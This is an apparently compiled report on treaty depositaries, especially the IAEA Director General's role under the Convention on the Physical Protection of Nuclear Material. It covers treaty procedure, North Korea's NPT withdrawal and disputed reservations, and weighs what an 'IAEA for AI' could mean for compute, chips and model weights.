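# Treaty-based security regimes for dangerous technologies: the IAEA as depositary and the lessons for AI

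## Background: nuclear material, the IAEA and the AI proposals that cite them

Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, states undertake to guard nuclear material against theft and, since a later amendment, nuclear facilities against sabotage. Negotiators adopted it in 1979, and it entered into force in 1987. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is its depositary, the official who keeps the original text and receives and circulates states' formal acts under the treaty. Some governments, scientists and company heads now want an international body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them name the IAEA as the model.

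### Why states guard nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power plants and to about 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and then has to be separated chemically. Both routes take large industrial plants that only states have managed to build, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief.

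Sarah Case Lackner, a former IAEA security officer, and her co-author Kara argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device with information that is already public. The main obstacle is then getting the nuclear material, so prevention depends mostly on guarding it.

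The convention's strictest level of protection, Category I, begins at only 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, or at 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Two kilograms of plutonium metal take up less room than a tennis ball. The IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes of June 2025, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), a repost of a news agency report. That stockpile contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than fifty times the Category I threshold.

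### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear specialists distinguish between three words whose meanings overlap in everyday English. Safety concerns accidents, such as the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power plant.

Security concerns people who intend harm, by theft or sabotage. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, before police caught him, largely by luck. He was authorized to be in the building, so guards at the fence would not have stopped him.

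Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for checking that a government does not divert nuclear material to weapons. They are currently difficult to apply in Iran. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in November 2026 that Iran had given no information about its declared material and facilities, and no access to them, since the war of June 2025 (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only once since then, to the Bushehr power plant.

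Safety and security overlap in practice. In a June 2026 statement, Grossi told the IAEA's Board that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had needed its diesel generators for backup power (IAEA 2026). The attack was a security matter because it was deliberate, but the danger it created, a reactor site short of electricity, is a standard safety problem.

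The distinction between security and safeguards matters most for the rest of this report. Under a security treaty, such as the physical protection convention, states agree to guard their own material well and can leave much of the checking to each other's good faith. Safeguards, which are the work of the inspectors who made the IAEA famous, address the worry that a state itself is cheating, so states cannot sensibly rely on good faith in the same way.

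### The agency

The IAEA dates from 1957. It reached 182 member states in September 2026, when Timor-Leste joined, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each state one vote. The Conference elects members of the agency's Board, approves the budget and admits new members (IAEA 2018).

The Board of Governors is smaller than the General Conference and meets more often, with 35 member states and about five meetings a year. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page, it approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards, and it appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. States have fought over seats on the Board since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of that dispute, during which the Board grew from 23 members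 to 35. Twelve member states still belong to none of the regional groups through which states qualify for a seat. An AI agency built on this model would probably face the same dispute from the start.

The Director General runs the staff. Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019 and in 2026 was also a candidate for Secretary-General of the United Nations, as Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* recounts. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, limits his powers. It requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states, subject to the Statute itself and the agency's agreements with them (FCDO, 1958). Inspectors enter a country because its government has consented to inspection.

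### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty text can exist for decades without binding any state. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording, and governments then sign it. Signing usually means that a state intends to join, not that it is bound by the terms, but in the meantime the state should do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Its parliament or cabinet then approves the text as the constitution requires, and the state sends the depositary a signed document called an instrument of ratification (some states prefer "acceptance" or "approval", with the same effect). A state that never signed can usually join later by sending an instrument of accession.

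Entry into force comes last. Most treaties set a condition for it, typically that the depositary has received a certain number of instruments. Until then, the treaty does not bind any state, even those that have already ratified it. A state becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it.

Under the IAEA's Statute, a state became a founding member by signing within ninety days of the opening for signature and then depositing an instrument of ratification. Every later member has needed a recommendation from the Board and the approval of the General Conference before depositing an instrument of acceptance. In September 2025, Grossi invited member states to hand him their instruments at a treaty event during the General Conference (IAEA, 2025).

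The main nuclear treaties fall into this order:

| Treaty | Text agreed | In force | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the IAEA | 1956 | 1957 | Founds the agency |
| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | 1968 | 1970 | Spread of weapons; safeguards |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1979 | 1987 | Security |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 1986 | 1986 | Safety |
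| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994 | 1996 | Safety |
| Amendment to the physical protection convention | 2005 | 2016 | Security |

The IAEA's *Treaties* page separates treaties that member states concluded under the agency's auspices, such as the physical protection convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, from treaties that only relate to its work. The NPT is in the second group. The agency is not a party to the NPT and conducts inspections under separate safeguards agreements, to which it is a party.

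The time between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force varies widely. States adopted the accident notification convention five months after Chernobyl, and it entered into force about a month later. The amendment on physical protection took eleven years. Mayhew records an even longer delay for an amendment to the Statute on the Board's composition, which came out of talks that ended in 1999 and was still not in force in 2026. An AI treaty that took as long as the physical protection amendment would enter into force with rules written for the AI systems of a decade earlier.

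### Chips, data centres, training runs and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Each of these operations is called a FLOP, and a high-end chip can perform on the order of 10^15 of them per second. Computing capacity of this kind is usually called "compute". Few companies design such chips, and fewer can manufacture the most advanced ones. Proposals to govern AI through its hardware rely on the fact that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

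Data centres link thousands of these chips so that they work almost as a single machine. This requires fast connections, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity; the largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. Such a site is hard to hide, but a crate of chips on its way there is easier to conceal because chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up.

A training run in a data centre produces a model. The computers feed the model examples, mostly text, and adjust its internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. A common rule of thumb for the total work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the count of internal numbers and D is the count of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion internal numbers on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If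 each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips finish in about 35 days. These figures are illustrative, and the largest runs are much bigger. Proposals for AI treaties often set their thresholds in FLOP because the number of chips and the time they run limit what anyone can train.

Model weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips to run them effectively has the model. At two bytes each, the 200 billion numbers in the example take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in under six minutes. The owner still has the original afterwards and may not notice the theft. Nuclear material can't be copied or sent over a network. Someone stealing weights may need only a network connection and a password, whereas Case Lackner and Kara think an attacker on the highest-risk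 nuclear sites would probably still need physical access, even with help from an AI model.

### What "an IAEA for AI" can mean

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Their reasons for the comparison include the strategic importance of both technologies and the fact that both have civil and military uses. Often, though, the argument rests on the scale of possible harm: people who fear a global catastrophe from AI look to 1945 as a time when governments faced one before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an IAEA-like body in 2023, and the comparison has since spread well beyond the industry. In September 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, by Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, cited nuclear weapons as a risk that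 the world had already learned to govern. In the same week, AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

Most of the analyses that Hatz reviewed also stress that the nuclear comparison may fit AI poorly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the work, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison on the modest ground that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, but the comparison helps only if it is clear which nuclear policy is being tested.

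Proposals for an international AI institution are often unclear about what its staff would do. In September 2026 the office of Finland's president released a joint statement on AI that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* describes it as a request that UN members explore a new international institution, and adds that the United States, China and India did not sign. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes the same initiative as a proposal for an international agency to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. These descriptions differ considerably, and neither specifies the staff's day-to-day work.

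About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October 2026 for an international body that would set rules for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The IAEA does comparable work by publishing safety standards and running its emergency centre.

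An AI agency could also carry out inspections. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for an agency that would track advanced chips, as the IAEA tracks uranium, and verify that their owners use them for safe purposes. Such safeguards depend on the consent of governments, which can withhold it, as Iran has, or grant it late, as Syria did. In the Hindustan Times article *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone*, Grossi reports that Syria's new government has let inspectors into Deir ez-Zor, the site of what the IAEA had judged was very likely a secret reactor.

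A bolder idea is to make the agency a custodian that physically holds the dangerous material or technology. This idea predates the IAEA. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international authority control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some AI writers have revived the idea, applying it to chips or a single international laboratory instead of uranium.

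The remaining possibility, which speeches mention least, is a treaty secretariat. It keeps the text, receives the instruments by which states join, notifies the other states and organises the meetings. The IAEA Director General does roughly this as depositary of the physical protection convention, a role that carries no right to enter buildings.

None of these four jobs includes punishment. Wasil points out that the IAEA can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council but has no authority to penalise it. Depending on which job is meant, a government that signs up to "an IAEA for AI" might be agreeing to a set of rules, to foreign inspectors in its data centres, to the surrender of its chips, or to an office in Vienna that keeps the treaty documents. The open questions are which of these jobs an AI treaty would need and which the nuclear model can supply.

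## What a treaty depositary does, and what it may not do

When two governments make a treaty, they exchange their ratifications. Thirty governments doing this pair by pair would need 435 exchanges, so negotiators began to sign a single copy and entrust it to one government, the depositary. This was usually the host of the conference, and it sent certified copies to the others. According to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999), only states served as depositaries until the League of Nations, and later the UN and its agencies, began to do so. By the end of 1993, the UN Secretary-General was depositary of 436 treaties.

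Articles 76 to 80 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, set out the general rules for depositaries. Under Article 76, negotiators may choose one or more states, an international organisation, or the organisation's chief administrative officer as depositary. Article 77 lists the depositary's default functions, which negotiators can change in their own treaty.

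### The functions in Article 77

Unless the states agree otherwise, the depositary must:

- keep the original text, along with any "full powers" (documents authorising a named person to act for a state);
- prepare certified copies, and any further language versions that the treaty requires, and send them to the parties and to the states entitled to join;
- receive signatures, and receive and keep instruments, notifications and other communications;
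- examine whether each of these is "in due and proper form" and, if necessary, raise the matter with the state that sent it;
- inform the parties and the states entitled to join of each such act;
- tell the states entitled to join when enough signatures or instruments have arrived for entry into force;
- register the treaty with the UN Secretariat;
- carry out the tasks that other articles of the Vienna Convention give to depositaries.

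The last item includes the depositary's functions under Articles 78 and 79. Under Article 78, states send their notices to the depositary instead of to each other, and a state counts as having received a notice only once the depositary has informed it of that notice.

Article 79 deals with mistakes in the text. The depositary notifies states of the error and the proposed correction, sets a time limit for objections, and corrects the text if no state objects. The Secretary-General normally allows 90 days. For the 1962 Coffee Agreement he allowed 30, because the errors were obviously typographical and 90 days would have run past the closing date for signature. A state may object that a proposed correction changes the substance of the treaty and is therefore an amendment, which should go through the amendment procedure. The Vienna Convention leaves open whether one objection is enough to block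 a correction, and the Secretary-General has handled objections by talking to the states that raised them.

Nothing on the list concerns whether a party keeps its promises. The depositary comes closest to exercising judgement when it examines documents, and it may examine only their form.

### One ratification, from arrival to effect

Suppose that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of a treaty that enters into force 90 days after the twentieth instrument of ratification is deposited. Nineteen have arrived, and a diplomat brings the twentieth to UN headquarters. Lawyers in the UN's Treaty Section first check that the treaty is open to that state, then check who signed the instrument. Only a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can commit a state without further proof of authority. The lawyers would reject an instrument signed by a trade minister, even for a trade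 treaty, unless one of those three had confirmed the minister's authority in writing.

The wording must also commit the state unambiguously, so a letter reporting that the government "intends to accede" is not enough. But the Secretary-General has no authority to check whether the government followed its own constitution, so an instrument issued without parliament's required approval would pass the examination if the right person had signed it.

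If something essential is missing, the lawyers contact the government and do not accept the deposit until it has fixed the problem. Some defects are trivial. For example, a state that has signed a treaty should ratify it rather than accede to it, but governments sometimes send an instrument of accession by mistake. The state's ambassador can then confirm that the document should count as a ratification.

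The date of deposit is normally the day an acceptable instrument reaches headquarters, even if checking it takes a few days longer. An instrument handed to a UN official in Geneva has no legal effect until it arrives in New York. This matters because the depositary has to know at any moment who has joined, and it would not know if deposits made elsewhere counted retroactively.

The Secretary-General then acknowledges the deposit and sends the other states a depositary notification. Since this is the twentieth instrument, the 90-day period begins. UN practice allows a state to withdraw its instrument before the treaty enters into force, but a withdrawal at this stage would not stop the 90-day period, and the treaty would enter into force among the remaining nineteen states. For a state that ratifies later, the treaty enters into force on a separate date, calculated under the treaty's rules.

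Finally, the Secretary-General registers and publishes the treaty. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires registration, and a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before a UN body. Under Article 80 of the Vienna Convention, appointing a depositary is enough to authorise it to register the treaty for all the parties.

### Impartiality and disagreements with the depositary

Article 76(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes the depositary's functions "international in character" and obliges it to perform them impartially. This duty continues even when the treaty is not in force between some of the parties, or when a state is in dispute with the depositary. A government acting as depositary must therefore process another government's treaty documents correctly even when relations between them are bad.

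If a state and the depositary disagree about how the depositary is doing its job, Article 77(2) requires the depositary to bring the question to the signatory and contracting states or, where appropriate, to the competent body of the organisation concerned, rather than settle it itself.

Senegal's attempt to leave two 1958 conventions on the law of the sea shows how a depositary handles a disputed withdrawal. Neither convention had a withdrawal clause, and the Secretary-General did not consider himself authorised to accept the notice. He circulated it to the states concerned, together with his correspondence with Senegal. The United Kingdom replied that no party could leave these conventions unilaterally and that it regarded Senegal as still bound. The Secretary-General circulated that reply too and added an explanatory footnote to his published list of treaties. He never ruled on whether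 Senegal had left, but his refusal to accept the notice still had consequences for Senegal.

Views of what a depositary's impartiality permits have shifted. When a review conference wanted the UN Secretary-General to encourage more states to join the convention against hostile environmental modification, he felt that a depositary should not make such an appeal. Within about a decade, the UN was running events to promote its treaties. *The Role of the Secretary-General of the United Nations as Depositary* (Hinojal-Oyarbide, 2019) describes how the office has become more involved in negotiations and campaigns for wider participation since about 2000. Hinojal-Oyarbide is a legal officer in the Treaty Section, so this is an insider's account. Inviting every state to join need not favour any of them, but it assumes that wider membership is desirable, a judgement that a strict registrar would leave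 to the parties.

### One state, several states or an official

A single government is the simplest choice of depositary, and sometimes the only one available. The United States holds the original of the UN Charter because the UN did not yet exist when its founders needed a depositary. But a government has its own interests and recognition policy, and is usually a party to the treaty it looks after.

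The head of an international organisation has a permanent legal staff and can ask the members for instructions. The IAEA Director General is in this position as depositary of the physical protection convention. An official may also decline to serve as depositary. The UN Secretary-General did so for an agreement establishing a textiles and clothing bureau, because the agreement appeared to conflict with the aims of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, some of whose instruments he already held.

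Officials have had the most trouble deciding what counts as a state. When the General Assembly adopted treaties open to "all States", the Secretary-General said he would not decide on his own initiative whether disputed territories qualified. In 1973 the Assembly reached an understanding that he would follow its practice and, where advisable, ask its opinion before accepting a document.

During the Cold War, another solution was to have several governments act as depositaries for the same treaty. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water had three: the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two Western powers did not recognise East Germany, but it could sign in Moscow, and its signature stood despite Britain's objection. When the Soviet government sent London a list of signatories that included East Germany, Britain refused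 to accept that part of the notification, as the Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963) reported.

The arrangement also served the other side. Moscow did not recognise the Republic of China on Taiwan, but that government signed the treaty in 1963 and ratified it in 1964, according to a note from the American depositary records reproduced in UNODA's *Treaties Database*. *Explanatory Memorandum, Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gregor 1963), a paper for the Czechoslovak foreign ministry, indicates that Moscow wanted to be a depositary because it hoped to prevent governments it did not recognise from ratifying. With three depositaries, it could keep such governments out of its own register only.

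The same three governments became depositaries of the NPT. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records that it opened for signature in their capitals on 1 July 1968 and that all three registered it with the UN on 25 May 1970. A state needs to deposit its instrument with only one of them. West Germany also declared that signing did not imply recognition of East Germany and created no legal relations between the two, in a statement reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). Both German states could thus renounce nuclear weapons without having to recognize each other, which justified the more complicated paperwork because the treaty needed both as parties.

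Having several depositaries complicates record-keeping because each keeps its own register. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* for the test ban treaty, for example, covers states that signed, ratified or acceded in London, so a full membership list requires combining the lists of all three depositaries. The UN Secretary-General once considered sharing the role for a customs convention on containers but decided against it because he expected duplicated work, and "unnecessary complications" if the depositaries followed different practices.

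### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

Article X of the NPT allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The article gives the depositaries no special role.

North Korea, a party since 1985, first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. The three depositary governments responded with a joint statement, which Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (*Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*, 1993). The governments questioned whether North Korea's reasons amounted to extraordinary events, urged it to retract, and invited the other parties to join them. This went well beyond forwarding communications. It was probably compatible with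 Article 76(2), because the duty of impartiality applies to the depositary's functions, and the three governments were also parties with their own opinions. But they issued the statement as "the Depositary Governments", so North Korea could reasonably have wondered whether they were speaking as depositaries or as parties.

North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT during talks with the United States and revived it on 10 January 2003. By its own count, most of the three-month notice period had already run in 1993. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that this left the Security Council one day to react. The Council did not act. If the revived notice required a new three-month period, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 10 April.

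The depositaries could not agree on North Korea's status after that date, according to Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. The UN therefore had no answer when the parties met in Geneva on 28 April, and the parties were also divided. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, took charge of North Korea's nameplate, which left the question unresolved but spared the meeting a vote or an argument about it. NTI's *Second NPT PrepCom* adds that the nameplate stayed in the conference room but was not displayed with those of the parties.

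In February 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported this to the Security Council, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. That finding came from the inspection system, and the NPT's depositaries had no comparable procedure for reaching a formal conclusion about North Korea's conduct.

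More than twenty years later, the legal position is no clearer. King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties and describes the country's withdrawal as "legally contested". In May 2026, during the parties' review conference, North Korea's envoy to the UN insisted that his country was not bound by the treaty, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). The argument over whether North Korea had to wait one day or three months lost most of its importance in April 2003, when even the longer period had run out. The harder issues are whether North Korea's reasons satisfied Article X and whether a state can withdraw from a treaty it is already violating.

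A single depositary would at least have had one register and one policy. But to strike North Korea off the list, or to keep it on, any depositary would have had to take a view on Article X, and the parties had not given anyone the authority to do that. This gap was in the treaty itself, and the three governments' disagreement made it more visible.

### Disputed reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Under the League of Nations, and at first under the UN, if a treaty did not mention reservations, every state already in it had to consent to a reservation, at least tacitly, so a single objection could keep the new state out.

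The Genocide Convention of 1948 exposed the weakness of this system. It had no clause on reservations and was to enter into force on the ninetieth day after the twentieth instrument was deposited. In 1950 the Secretary-General, as depositary, could not tell whether he had twenty, because some instruments contained reservations to which other states had objected. The convention's entry into force depended on whether he counted them. He took the problem to the General Assembly, which asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

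On 28 May 1951 the Court answered, by seven votes to five, that a state could be a party despite objections if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. A party that objected to a reservation as incompatible could treat the reserving state as outside the convention. State A might therefore have treaty relations with B, and B with C, while A and C had none with each other. This allowed wider membership, but the parties would no longer all have the same obligations towards one another.

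The test requires a legal judgement about each reservation. In January 1952 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General, as depositary, to accept documents containing reservations or objections without judging their legal effect, and to send them to all the states concerned. At first the instruction covered the Genocide Convention and future treaties. In 1959 the Assembly extended it to earlier treaties concluded under UN auspices, unless those treaties provided otherwise.

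Under this system, any pressure on a reserving state comes from other states. Chile joined the convention against torture with a reservation that would let it accept the defence of superior orders from a soldier who had challenged an order to torture and then received it again. Several states objected. The Secretary-General only circulated the texts, and Chile eventually withdrew the reservation.

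The Secretary-General still had to count instruments to determine when a treaty entered into force, and for a while he tried to do this neutrally. When contested instruments affected the total, he announced that the treaty had entered into force unless a contracting state objected within 90 days to counting them. The Convention on the High Seas entered into force on 30 September 1962, but he did not register it until January 1963. No state ever objected, and the United Nations lawyers concluded that delaying the announcement implied as much of a judgement as making it. The Secretary-General now counts every instrument he has accepted, whatever reservations come with it. A depositary therefore cannot avoid choosing a rule for counting, but it can choose one that treats all states alike.

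If a treaty forbids reservations, the Secretary-General refuses any instrument that plainly contains one, but states rarely make it so plain. When one government attached an "observation" to its ratification, he accepted the deposit only after it had confirmed that the observation was not a reservation. He was more lenient with the Philippines, which joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea with a "statement" denying foreign ships transit rights through certain straits. Although the convention allows no reservations, he circulated the text. Other states objected that the statement was a disguised reservation, and the Philippines assured them that it would abide by the convention.

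When a state makes a reservation to a treaty that founds an organisation, the Secretary-General refers the reservation to that organisation. In 1948 he could not say whether the United States had joined the World Health Organization until the World Health Assembly had accepted the American reservation.

### Is the role purely clerical?

There is a good case that the depositary's role is clerical. Almost all the duties in Article 77 are those of a registrar, and Article 77(2) refers disagreements back to the states. The General Assembly has told the Secretary-General not to judge reservations, and he has said he is not competent to decide which disputed territories are states. The depositary's opinion did not determine what a state owed under the treaty in any of the disputes above.

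But a registrar who decides when a document takes effect, and when anyone else hears about it, has some influence. A 1956 convention against slavery was open for accession "after 1 July 1957". Cambodia's instrument reached the Secretary-General before that date, and on a literal reading he should have held it. He accepted it on 12 June because he thought the drafting history justified a more generous reading. Most people would probably agree with him, but he had to interpret the treaty to reach that decision, which goes beyond filing documents.

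A depositary that delays circulating a notice can deprive other parties of timely information. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that suspends certain rights in an emergency must immediately inform the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary. Some governments described their emergency measures without naming the articles they had suspended. For years, the Secretary-General held such notices until the government supplied the missing details, which sometimes took a considerable time. This was meant to make the notices precise, but it left other governments without formal notice while the emergency was under way. The Secretary-General now circulates the notice at once, and the details follow later.

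The Secretary-General has also made decisions about status, despite his disclaimer. The UN had long treated the Cook Islands as less than independent because New Zealand handled their foreign affairs and defence. After the World Health Organization admitted them in 1984, he concluded that they could join treaties open to all states. He did not ask the General Assembly, reasoning that it would have given the same answer. He was more cautious with the Marshall Islands. They were still under a UN trusteeship, and there were doubts about how they had joined the International Civil Aviation Organization, so he declined to act on their instruments until the Security Council determined in 1990 that the trusteeship had ended.

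A depositary has some discretion, so "purely clerical" is too strong a description of its role. That discretion is mostly over whether and when a document counts, and much less over what the treaty requires. It also seems to be widest where the stakes are low. The Secretary-General could settle the Cook Islands' position largely alone, but three of the world's most powerful governments could not agree on what to write in the register about North Korea.

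## The IAEA Director General as depositary of the physical protection convention

Besides the usual registrar's duties of a depositary, the physical protection convention requires the Director General of the IAEA to circulate the parties' laws, convene their conferences and handle their proposals to change the text. These extra duties give the Director General limited power to act independently, because most of them begin with a request or a document from states. The history of the convention's Amendment is the fullest record of how these duties work. The Amendment entered into force about seventeen years after the first complaints about the convention.

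### The treaties in his keeping

The agency's Office of Legal Affairs does the daily work on the Director General's behalf. Its lawyers hold the original texts, receive instruments, and notify states and the United Nations of each treaty's status, according to the IAEA. The physical protection convention is one of about a dozen treaties that they look after. The main ones appear in the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026):

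- on security, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its Amendment;
- on accidents, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency;
- on safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and a joint convention on the safe handling of spent fuel and radioactive waste;
- on compensation, the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the protocol that amends it, the Joint Protocol that links it to a parallel treaty signed in Paris, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage;
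- on the agency's own legal position, the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA.

Some of these treaties give the agency's staff work beyond a depositary's record-keeping, according to the IAEA's *Conventions* page. Under the early notification convention, for example, the agency passes on news of an accident, which is a job for an emergency centre.

The Director General is not the depositary of the IAEA's own Statute or of the NPT. The United States government is the depositary of the Statute, as it is of the UN Charter, because neither organisation existed when its founding treaty was adopted. The NPT has three governments as depositaries. The Director General has reported on North Korea's breaches of its safeguards agreement, but he has never had to decide whether North Korea belongs on the NPT's list of parties.

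### What the convention adds to the default role

Articles 14 to 23 of the original convention, which King's College London reprints, contain the depositary's tasks. Most of them have a trigger that lies with the parties:

| Article | What sets the task off | What the Director General must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | A party sends its laws on physical protection | Pass them to all parties periodically |
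| 14 | A party reports the outcome of a prosecution | Inform all states |
| 16 | Five years pass after entry into force | Convene a review conference |
| 16 | A majority of parties request another, at least five years later | Convene it |
| 20 | A party proposes an amendment | Circulate it immediately to all parties |
| 20 | A majority of parties request a conference on the proposal | Invite all parties, at least thirty days ahead |
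| 21 | A party gives written notice that it is leaving | Receive the notice and inform all states |

Only the first review conference depends on the calendar alone.

Article 14 comes closest to making the depositary a supervisor, but the Director General only passes on the laws that parties send him. The article gives him no authority to assess those laws or to penalise a state that sends nothing. Oman accepted the Amendment in June 2022 and had still not submitted its implementing legislation in February 2025, according to NTI. A state also need not report a prosecution if the offence involves material in domestic use, storage or transport and both the suspect and the material stay in the country.

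Leaving the convention is easier than leaving the NPT. Under Article 21 a party gives written notice, need not give reasons, and ceases to be a member 180 days after the depositary receives the notice. North Korea's notice under the NPT raised the question of whether its reasons were good enough, but the depositary of the physical protection convention would only have to record the date of such a notice.

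### From a complaint to a conference

The original convention dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport, because states considered domestic protection their own affair. In 1999 several of them told the agency that the convention was incomplete. The Director General convened an open meeting of experts that November, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The convention does not require the depositary to do this, and only a party may propose an amendment. He was acting as the head of an agency that works on nuclear security. A depositary without such an agency would have had to wait for a government to act first.

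By May 2001 the experts had concluded that there was "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime". According to his report, the Director General convened a second group, of lawyers and technical specialists, on 9 September 2001 to draft the changes. The amendment process therefore began before the attacks of 11 September, to which NTI traces it, although the attacks may well have made governments more willing to agree.

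The drafting group met six times in Vienna between December 2001 and March 2003, and its members still disagreed on some provisions at the end. The Director General sent the group's report to all the parties in June 2003. The procedure under Article 20 began a year later, once Austria and 24 co-sponsoring states had submitted a formal proposal. On 5 July 2004 the Director General circulated the proposal and asked the parties whether he should, as depositary, call a conference.

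It took more than six months for a majority of the parties to request a conference. By 19 January 2005 the Director General had received 55 requests, and on 3 February he invited all the parties to Vienna. Eighty-eight of them attended in July, along with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), an organisation of European states that is a party in its own right. Eighteen states outside the convention sent observers.

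Article 20 requires a two-thirds majority of all parties to adopt an amendment, so every absent state in effect counts as a vote against. The conference adopted the Amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, so it did not need to test this rule. Representatives of 81 states signed the Final Act, which formally recorded the conference but did not commit any of them to the new text. The Amendment itself required no signature. On 25 July the Director General sent certified copies to the parties and Euratom and invited governments to deposit their acceptances as soon as they could. Turkmenistan did so in September, but most of the others took years.

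### Two thirds of a growing number

The original convention needed 21 instruments to enter into force. The Amendment needed acceptances from two thirds of the parties, so the number required rose as more states joined the original convention.

In January 2005, 55 requests were a majority, so the convention had at most 109 parties, and 73 acceptances would have been enough to reach the two-thirds threshold. According to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016), the convention had 152 parties by May 2016, so the threshold had risen to 102.

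Two out of every three new parties raised the target by one. It was 100 for 150 parties, 101 for 151, and 102 for either 152 or 153. A new party moved the Amendment further from its target only if it joined the original convention and left the Amendment for later, since a state that accepted both at the same time also added one to the acceptances.

Kyrgyzstan seems to have accidentally raised the number of states needed to bring the Amendment into force. When the United States ratified the Amendment on 31 July 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry promised to help secure the 14 states still needed. Botswana and Iceland accepted it over the next three months, which should have left 12, but NTI counted 13 on 27 October. Kyrgyzstan had joined the original convention on 15 September, hoping to join the Amendment soon afterwards. If Kerry's and NTI's counts are both right, its accession probably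 raised the membership from 151 to 152 and the number of acceptances needed from 101 to 102. Kyrgyzstan accepted the Amendment a year later, when it was already in force.

The acceptance dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* allow an estimate of the delay caused by the moving target. Colombia was the 73rd state to accept, on 18 February 2014. If the target had stayed at 73, the Amendment would have entered into force that March, about two years earlier than it did. The growth in membership therefore accounts for roughly two of the eleven years. During the other nine, governments and parliaments were occupied with other matters. The United States, which had helped to run the 2005 conference, took ten years to ratify.

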